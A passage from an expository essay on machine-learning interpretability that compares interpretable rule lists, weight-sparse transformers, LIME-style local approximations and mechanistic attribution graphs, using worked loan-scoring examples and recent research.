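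Neither is very accurate. Predicting that nobody will be re-arrested would have been right for 54% of these people. COMPAS is also a fairly weak test of whether complex models do better, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Matching it shows that the courts gain no accuracy from secrecy, but a more complex model might still be more accurate. Better evidence against that is that the rule lists also matched random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

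Reading the rules also helped with the dispute about race. Both the lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. The lists use only age, sex and prior offences, and the black defendants in these records were younger on average and had more prior offences, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues do not claim that this makes the lists fair, but a critic can dispute a particular rule, which is impossible with a secret score.

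### Why a simple model might fit as well

Rudin gives a general reason to expect such results. Many different models often come close to the best accuracy on the same data. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

For example, suppose that one in 10,000 of all possible models is accurate enough, and that three-rule lists are as likely to be accurate as any other model. Of the 1.77 million lists that CORELS could have built, about 177 would then be accurate enough, and the court would need only one. This result depends mostly on the second assumption, which is reasonable for re-arrest because re-arrest depends on a few known facts and a great deal of chance. The same assumption would be absurd for image recognition, where a three-rule list might have to recognise a bird from the brightness of three pixels.

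Nobody can count all possible models in practice, but similar performance across learning methods is a rough sign of a large Rashomon set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that where the set was large, most methods performed about equally well, and simple accurate models existed. It advises running several standard methods first, then making the harder search for an interpretable model if they perform similarly. Noise seems to be one cause of large sets. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, found that noisier data raise the Rashomon ratio when analysts train models in the usual way.

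Rudin's own cases fit this pattern. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more, because the team could find and fix errors in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

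All of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound, where the inputs are pixels and audio samples. Rudin's group added a layer to an image-classifying neural network to compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on, and the comparisons do determine the answer. But the layers underneath are those of an ordinary deep network, so a person can see which parts the network treats as similar but not why.

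### Simple kinds of model can be long

Lipton's point about the thousand-term loan rule applies to linear models, rule lists and decision trees. Any of them can grow too long to follow, so choosing one doesn't guarantee that a person can follow it. Keeping a linear model short can also make its inputs harder to understand. In one case Lipton describes, linear models approached a neural network's accuracy only with inputs so heavily processed that they had lost their intuitive meaning.

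Rudin can accept most of this. CORELS penalises every extra rule, and its lists are readable because this limits their length. Problems where every accurate model is long are harder, but Rudin answers that a long model can still give short explanations. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one, because it is a complete reason for the refusal and exactly what the model computed.

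This works well for explaining refusals. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how to get the loan, because she may meet other conditions that the bank hasn't shown her. A regulator who wants to know how the bank decides in general still has to read several hundred conditions.

### Language models with few connections

No short rule list can write an essay or a computer program. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on GPT-4's 16 million features, has since tried to keep part of Rudin's idea by making a language model whose units have very few connections. A unit that takes input from only a few others has little room to mix unrelated concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in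 each table of weights to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

They then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. In one, it must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could do the task while the rest of the model was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. When they deleted a circuit and left the rest of the model running, the model did much worse on that circuit's task.

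The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head (a component that copies information between places in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

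A second circuit allowed a stricter test. The model must end a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the complete model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had built into the tasks is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

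Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. A one-day training run would take between three months and nearly three years on the same hardware. This is partly because modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and gain little when the zeros are scattered. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while Qwen3.5-27B has 27 billion weights in total. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes doing so as a challenge.

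These models are not simple enough to follow whole, either. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had picked for looking simple. They expect the circuits behind complex behaviour in a more capable model to be extremely large, and people might need automated tools to read them. Their result is closer to Lipton's decomposability, in which each part makes sense by itself, than to simulatability.

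### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A small circuit is a simplified stand-in for the model it came from, so Rudin's objection also applies to it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most comparisons. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search may be building circuits rather than discovering them.

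Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, but many circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences. According to the replication, the fault lies with the search method and not sparse training. The replication also mostly froze deleted parts at zero instead of at their average, which may have worsened the results. The bracket circuit is less exposed to this criticism because the researchers checked their prediction on the complete model.

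### Follow-ups in 2026

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short description of the places in a text where removing it mattered. They then restored the weight only in the places that fitted the description. The description passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%. On repeated tests with new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had descriptions that passed, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the non-zero weights in even the better sparse model still have no short description that passes.

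Limiting how many neurons are active may be a more efficient way to get readable parts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each neuron in a sample and used it to predict which new texts would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons in ordinary networks are already understandable, so special training may be unnecessary.

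The company Guide Labs has taken this approach to the largest scale. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, which can trace any group of words it writes to parts of the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to training data. They report that it is competitive with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and that interpretability improves with scale. These results are good evidence against the idea that interpretability always makes a model less capable. But "interpretable" means something weaker here than it does for the rule list, because a person can learn which concepts contributed to a sentence without being able to work through how the model combined them.

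Others have tried to bring the benefits of sparsity to existing models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no second model and instead approximates a dense table of weights as the product of two sparse ones. The paper does this for every attention and processing table in GPT-2 Small, and for a single table in Qwen3.5-27B. Both methods are far more practical than replacing today's language models with sparse ones, but they explain a dense model through something that only approximates it, which is what Rudin wanted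 to avoid.

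## Second view: give a short approximation suited to the listener

Rudin objects to approximate explanations because some of them are wrong. Other researchers reply that people never give each other complete explanations. A doctor explaining a diagnosis mentions a few symptoms and leaves out most of what she knows about medicine. On this view, a bank can keep its neural network and give each applicant a short, approximate account of the decision, chosen for what she wants to know and can follow. Nobody has to read the full list of features, so it doesn't matter that the list is too long to read.

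### What people expect from an explanation

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. People rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number. Their questions are also contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative.

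Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, insects and similar animals. If someone asks why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, the program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but one difference is enough. If someone asks why another picture shows a bee rather than a fly, the answer needs a different feature, such as the bee's stinger or its four wings instead of two, because both insects have six legs.

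A loan refusal can likewise have several explanations. Under the three-term loan rule, the applicant scored −0.9. A neighbour with the same debt and equally old accounts but no late payments would score +0.6, so the late payments explain the whole difference. A neighbour with three late payments but no debt would score +0.9, and in that comparison the debt explains the whole difference. Each explanation is complete for the question it answers. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller co-wrote, argues that contrastive questions are often easier to answer because the explainer needs only the difference between two cases, not every cause. A ranking has the same order for every question, so it can't adapt to the comparison being made.

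These findings describe what people usually do, and Miller warns that cognitive biases affect which causes they pick. The findings don't show that one or two causes are always enough. Someone explaining a neural network also has to find the causes before choosing among them.

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) say a good explanation is both easy to understand and faithful, but they think these aims almost always conflict. A full trace of a prediction by a network with millions of units is far too complex to understand, and any simplification makes the explanation less faithful. They want the explanation to depend on the audience, because a house buyer whose mortgage application failed has different concerns from a developer debugging the model.

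Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, disagree that every simplification reduces fidelity. They argue that an explanation that leaves something out is less complete but still faithful if everything it contains is true. That seems right. A letter to the applicant may mention only her late payments, but it can't call them the only reason, because she would also have got the loan if she hadn't had the debt.

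### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used way to produce short approximations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They argued that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't reasonably be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. LIME therefore fits a small surrogate model that has to imitate the original only near the input in question. It uses only the original model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

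1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model, which adds up one number for each part that is present, so that it matches the original model's outputs as well as possible, especially on the copies with large weights.
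5. Show the user the numbers.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g).

Here f is the model and x is the input. The weight of an altered copy z is π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. L measures how much g differs from f near x, and is the sum of π<sub>x</sub>(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies. Ω measures the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations with at most K parts and to infinity for longer ones, so K is a strict limit. They used a fixed K, such as 6 or 10, but suggested it could be as large as the user can handle. Finding the best K parts exactly takes too long when there are many to choose from, so LIME selects them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero.

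A small example is the loan network's unit that combines debt and late payments. Its activation for the applicant was 1.7. These two parts allow only four combinations, so the example uses each one once instead of sampling. D² is the number of parts removed, and σ is 1.

| Debt | Late payments | Unit's activation | Weight | LIME's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1.7 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
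| kept | removed | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| removed | kept | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0.14 | −0.53 |

The best linear model starts from −0.53, adds 0.93 if the debt is present and 1.23 if the late payments are present. It is most accurate for the applicant's actual case and least accurate for the copy with both parts missing, because that copy has the smallest weight. L is 0.07, and the linear model accounts for 92% of the weighted variation in the activation.

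If K is 1, LIME has to drop one of the parts. Keeping the late payments gives the better fit, but L rises to 0.39 and the linear model accounts for only 59% of the variation. The explanation now leaves out debt, although removing the debt would lower the activation from 1.7 to 0.5.

Even a rough approximation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". On websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these misleading words did worse on the test posts, at 88.6%, but better on the websites, at 69.0%. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on the websites. A user can catch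 this flaw by noticing a single word that shouldn't matter, even if the explanation leaves out much else.

Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained models that used at most ten features for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. But LIME could list ten features too, so it never had to leave out anything important. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well LIME works on models whose predictions depend on thousands of features.

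### The argument from idealisation

LIME calculates its answers differently from the model it explains, and they are sometimes wrong. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both points but argues that they don't prevent understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults. Philosophers of science, including Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and Michael Strevens, call the deliberate falsehoods in such models idealisations.

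The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and didn't attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. When one mole of carbon dioxide fills 25 litres at 27 °C, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. When the same amount is compressed into half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. Students still learn something true about gases from the ideal gas law, and physicists know when it is too inaccurate to use.

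Potochnik's example departs further from the truth. Vampire bats feed other bats that failed to find a meal, and biologists explain how this could have evolved with a model in which the population is infinite and bats reproduce asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution. The model leaves them out so that biologists can see one pattern clearly: bats do better in the long run by returning favours.

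Fleisher argues that LIME has similar benefits. Its linear model is simple enough to work out on paper. When LIME gives part of the input a zero, or greys out a patch of a photograph, the user learns that this part made no important difference. LIME also concentrates on small changes to the input, which directs attention to changes that people might actually make. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) defends the similar view that simplified models adapted to their users can lead indirectly to objective understanding.

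The comparison is weakest where LIME gives a part the number zero. Physicists ignore the forces between molecules because they hardly matter at low pressure, but LIME may give a part zero only because the list is full, as happened to the applicant's debt when K was 1. The user can't tell whether a missing part was unimportant or just didn't fit.

### What an explanation may leave out

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tests LIME against Strevens's condition that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this condition at low pressure, but a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution did not. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers had to drop the simplification.

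Sullivan proposes several ways to check the condition for AI. One, called elimination, removes the features the explanation treats as irrelevant, in every combination, and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. An explanation of the loan rule that mentions only debt and late payments passes, because without the age of her accounts the applicant would have scored −1.3 instead of −0.9, and the bank would still have refused her. The one-part explanation of the network's unit could fail. If the bank refused anyone whose activation was above 1, removing the debt would lower the applicant's activation to 0.5 and reverse the decision.

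What an explanation can safely leave out also depends on the question. The explanation of the applicant's refusal left out the age of her accounts, which doesn't affect the answer to why the bank refused her. But suppose she wants to know how many late payments she has to clear from her record. Clearing two would raise her score to +0.1, which is enough for the loan. If she ignores the age of her accounts, she will calculate that she has to clear all three.

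Sullivan concludes that LIME often fails the condition, and so does SHAP, the standard software for computing Shapley values. In one comparison she cites, the best method of this kind matched the black box about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers made both LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most. This evidence is indirect, since Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination itself. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare so far, and defends only the claim that they are possible in principle.

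Sullivan also points out that the ideal gas law works partly because its users know enough physics to see where it is false. A loan applicant doesn't know enough about neural networks to do the same, so someone has to tell her where an approximate explanation is false.

### Changes outside the range

A local approximation can mislead people who consider changes only slightly larger than those it covers. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 0.5. For an applicant at 0.6, an approximation based on changes of up to 0.05 gives debt no importance, because the bank refuses every altered copy of her application. Yet she could get the loan by paying off a sixth of her debt. Fleisher defends the focus on small changes as more useful to applicants, but an applicant's idea of a small change may not match the range the method uses.

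Stating the range solves much of this problem. "Changing your debt ratio by up to 0.05 would have made no difference" is true, and it might prompt her to ask about larger changes. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest showing the user an estimate of how faithful each explanation is. A letter that mentions only late payments could add that they account for 59% of the variation in cases close to hers. She would then know that the letter leaves out something important, but not that it is her debt.

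### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use LIME, SHAP and similar explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

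Such disagreements can arise even when every method works as intended. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, all measure the effect of removing features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

An attribution's sign can depend on how the method removes features. The loan rule adds 0.1 for each year of account age, and the applicant's account is four years old. Account age contributes +0.4 if the method removes it by setting it to zero, but −0.6 if the method replaces it with a typical applicant's ten years.

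Different ways of summarising influence can rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose a risk score adds 1 for high debt, late payments or both, and 0.4 for a short credit history, and an applicant has all three problems. Removing one feature at a time gives 0.4 to credit history and zero to the others, because either debt or late payments alone is enough to add the full 1. The Shapley values are 0.5 for debt, 0.5 for late payments and 0.4 for credit history, so credit history ranks last instead of first.

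LIME's results also depend on its settings. For the unit in the loan network, it gave 0.93 to debt and 1.23 to late payments. A very small σ would bring these numbers close to 1.2 and 1.5, the effects of removing each feature separately, while a very large σ would bring them close to the Shapley values, 0.7 and 1.0.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only when they measure the same quantity in the same way. Two explanations that seem to conflict can therefore both be true if their methods measure different quantities. This doesn't help an applicant who receives one letter and doesn't know which quantity the bank's method measured.

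Some of the variation is noise. LIME and one common version of SHAP use random samples, so running either again on an unchanged input shifts the attributions, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes. Larger samples reduce this noise but don't affect the other sources of variation. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends that analysts investigate disagreement before accepting an explanation or acting on a prediction. This is good advice for analysts, who have several methods and time to compare them.

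### Putting comprehension first

If several explanations of one decision are defensible, whoever writes the letter can pick the most agreeable, which Sullivan calls explanation hacking. The audience may not object, because people don't judge explanations by accuracy alone. Weld and Bansal cite experiments in which people preferred explanations with a single clause to longer ones, even when the longer ones were more probable. Other experiments found that merely explaining a claim makes people more likely to believe it. A bank that kept the letters that drew the fewest complaints would be selecting them for plausibility.

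Meske and colleagues want designers to put comprehension first. They describe an AI system that recommends changing a patient's dose of medication and lists attributions such as +0.12 for age and −0.08 for blood pressure. The list describes how the system decided, but a nurse needs to know why the change makes sense for this patient. They propose using language models to explain such recommendations by drawing on medical knowledge and the patient's circumstances, in words that suit the nurse's experience and command of the language. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and none said they wanted to understand the algorithm.

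Meske and colleagues try to prevent persuasive falsehoods by treating fidelity, factual truth and agreement with professional knowledge as separate requirements that plausibility can't replace. An explanation may omit details, though fewer when the stakes are higher. It may also restate the decision in coarser terms if it keeps what mattered to the outcome and makes clear that it is approximate. But it must never give a reason that the decision doesn't support.

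These are sensible rules, but the interviews don't show that language models can follow them. Meske and colleagues also interviewed six AI experts, one of whom warned that the further an explanation moves from the model's numbers, the harder it is to trace where its information came from. The evidence about what nurses want is also weak. Much of what they asked for was help with writing records, or videos on tasks like applying a bandage, so their lack of interest in algorithms may only mean they had more pressing problems.

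Weld and Bansal's solution is to let people ask follow-up questions. In their invented example, a network classifies a photograph as a fish, and LIME's explanation makes the user worry that the network is relying on the background. She asks to see the training pictures that most influenced the answer, then removes the background from the photograph and runs the network again. Rerunning the network is a better check on the explanation than asking whether she found it satisfying, because the new answer might contradict the explanation.

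Follow-up questions help only people who suspect something is wrong, and an applicant who receives a convincing but false letter has no reason to ask any. LIME also can't answer every question. It can remove words from a prompt and measure which ones affected a language model's answer, but explaining how the model got from those words to its answer requires a method that looks inside the network.

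## Third view: take the model apart, then compress the parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do and how they combine to produce its outputs. Researchers who favour it agree that nobody can read a million features. They argue that one should first find the features the model actually uses, then look for patterns that reduce them to a number people can understand.

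### Olah's hope for larger structure

Chris Olah of Anthropic gave the best-known statement of this plan in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), where he explains why the small parts have to come first. Suppose someone expects an image network to detect dogs' heads and looks for a detector in one of its layers. That layer may only detect snouts, fur and eyes, but together these predict a dog's head so well that the search will seem to succeed. But researchers can settle claims about a small enough circuit almost mathematically. Programmers rarely read machine instructions, but they can when they need to check what a program does, and Olah wants features and circuits to serve the same purpose.

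Interesting explanations would then use larger units. *Interpretability Dreams* compares these to organs in anatomy or brain regions in neuroscience. Olah expects them mainly because features come in families. An image network may have many copies of one curve detector, each for a different angle, with the connections between them varying in the same regular way. Some language models have neurons for a particular word in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 1,000 words in each of 50 languages, one rule and two lists, totalling 1,050 entries, would describe all 50,000 features. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand without reading the entries because they know how it is organised.

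The connections between features might also show which ones belong together. In image networks whose layers divide into separate branches, similar neurons end up in the same branch during training, and a small experiment found a similar arrangement in networks without branches. Olah expects superposition to hide this arrangement in language models, because superposition works best when the overlapping features are unrelated.

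A more general argument starts from the number of possible activations, which grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Features make these activations manageable because a person can think about one feature at a time. If there are too many features, perhaps they can be described in the same way, using a smaller set of parts.

Most of this evidence comes from image networks, and Olah calls the ideas "extremely speculative and uncertain". Families of features make it reasonable to hope that people could understand a whole model, but a model could have thousands of tidy families and still be too complicated. Researchers have made more progress on the smaller problem of explaining a single output.

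### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have used the fact that Dallas is in Texas, or memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

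The first step is to build a replacement model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and processing layers, which work on each token separately. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the processing layers. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later processing layer. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token.

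A replacement model imitates the original only roughly. Ameisen and colleagues also built replacement models for a small research model with 18 layers, and the best one predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original predicted the next token with more than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which correct the transcoder's errors at each layer and token. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes make up the difference. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace it to a cause, so a graph that depends heavily on error nodes explains little.

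The next step is to draw the connections between features. A connection's strength is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features. With attention held fixed, the strengths of the connections into a feature add up to its total input before the cut-off.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph by measuring each node's influence on the answer, including its influence through other nodes. They ignore signs and turn the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

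A + A² + A³ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 50% of its input from features that promote saying "Austin", 30% from Texas features, 10% from Dallas features and 10% from error nodes. The "say Austin" features get 60% of their input from the Texas features. The total influence of the Texas features is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Ranking features by direct contribution would put "say Austin" first, which is hardly informative, but counting indirect paths puts Texas ahead.

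By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, and then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. This pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections, and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which implies thousands of nodes and millions of connections before pruning.

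Ameisen and colleagues give exact counts for another short prompt, in which the research model completes the acronym of an invented organisation. Completeness here is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for. Error nodes and pruned nodes both count as missing.

| Share of influence the pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
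| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score only a little, but cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 12 points. A person could perhaps follow a graph of 27 nodes, but it is missing over 40% of the inputs.

After pruning, the researchers merge nodes by hand into groups called supernodes. For example, one feature responds to text about law and government in Texas. That focus doesn't matter for this prompt, so they group the feature with the other Texas features under the label "Texas". The merged diagram can be described in a few sentences. "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which promotes the answer. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

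This explanation is much better than a ranking because it describes how the features work together. However, the researchers selected this example from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, a trained person usually needs only one or two hours to understand the overall picture.

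Copying the attention patterns causes some of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces that prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the more interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 method that adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

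### Whether the groups are the researcher's own story

The people who named the groups already knew that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is its capital, so a sceptic could say that they sorted the features until the groups matched the way a person would answer. Ameisen and colleagues concede that grouping is "inherently somewhat subjective". They tried several automatic ways to cluster features, but none produced all the groups they needed. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only register that a prompt is about arithmetic.

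The sceptic's suspicion can be tested, because a diagram implies what will happen when someone changes the model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and labels before testing them by changing Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

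They then ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland, which is in California, and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the "Texas" group in the Dallas prompt and activated the California group instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because if the "Texas" group had been an arbitrary collection of features, replacing it would probably have produced nonsense or left the answer unchanged.

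Some successful tests are stronger evidence than others. The method holds the altered layers at fixed values, so the direct effects on features in those layers automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and they usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so their tests are better evidence for which groups matter than for how much each one matters.

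A finer test removes one feature at a time, with no grouping. Across 20 prompts on the research model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. This is good evidence for the connections, but it doesn't test the groups.

Outsiders can repeat such experiments on other models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool that builds the graphs and lets users set features to any value. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tries to automate the grouping, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts on one small model, Gemma-2-2B.

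Two different groupings could both pass the Sacramento test. Choosing between them requires some measure of which is the better summary.

### Description length

One such measure is description length, the number of bits needed to state something. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The minimum description length principle recommends the explanation with the smallest total of

L(E) + L(D | E),

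where L(E) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation E, and L(D | E) is the number needed to correct what it fails to predict about the data D. If an explanation gives probability p to what actually happens, the correction costs −log₂ p bits. An explanation that gives "Austin" a probability of one half costs 1 bit to correct, and one that gives it 1 in 1,024 costs 10. Adding detail to an explanation is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in corrections than it takes to state.

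This puts a number on the problem of too many features. Suppose 300 features out of a million are active on a token. The number of ways to choose 300 from a million is C(1,000,000, 300), so saying which ones are active takes

log₂ C(1,000,000, 300) ≈ 3,900 bits.

That is roughly 3,900 yes-or-no answers for one token in one layer, before saying how strongly each feature is active.

Suppose the features fall into 1,000 families of 1,000, and the 300 active ones always belong to five families. Naming the five families takes log₂ C(1,000, 5) ≈ 43 bits. Picking out the 300 features from the 5,000 in those families takes about 1,630 more, for a total of about 1,675. If only the choice of families matters, 43 bits are enough.

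The list of which feature belongs to which family takes about 10 million bits, but it has to be stated only once. At a saving of over 2,200 bits per token, the total saving exceeds the length of the list after about 4,400 tokens. If the 300 features were instead scattered at random over the families, the list would save nothing. Olah's hope for larger structure depends on real features being more like the first case. A sceptic can also use the bit count to compare groupings fairly, because an invented grouping will usually need more corrections on new prompts than one that follows the model's own organisation.

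A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is when opened in a text editor. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. The explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations, so that a person can learn them one at a time. This requirement is sensible for reading activations but hard to meet for computations like the loan rule that uses AND, where the effect of debt depends on late payments.

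### Choosing how long the list should be

Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose between sparse autoencoders. If a list has D features, of which k are active on average, and each strength takes B bits to state, then describing one set of activations takes at most about

k × (B + log₂ D) bits.

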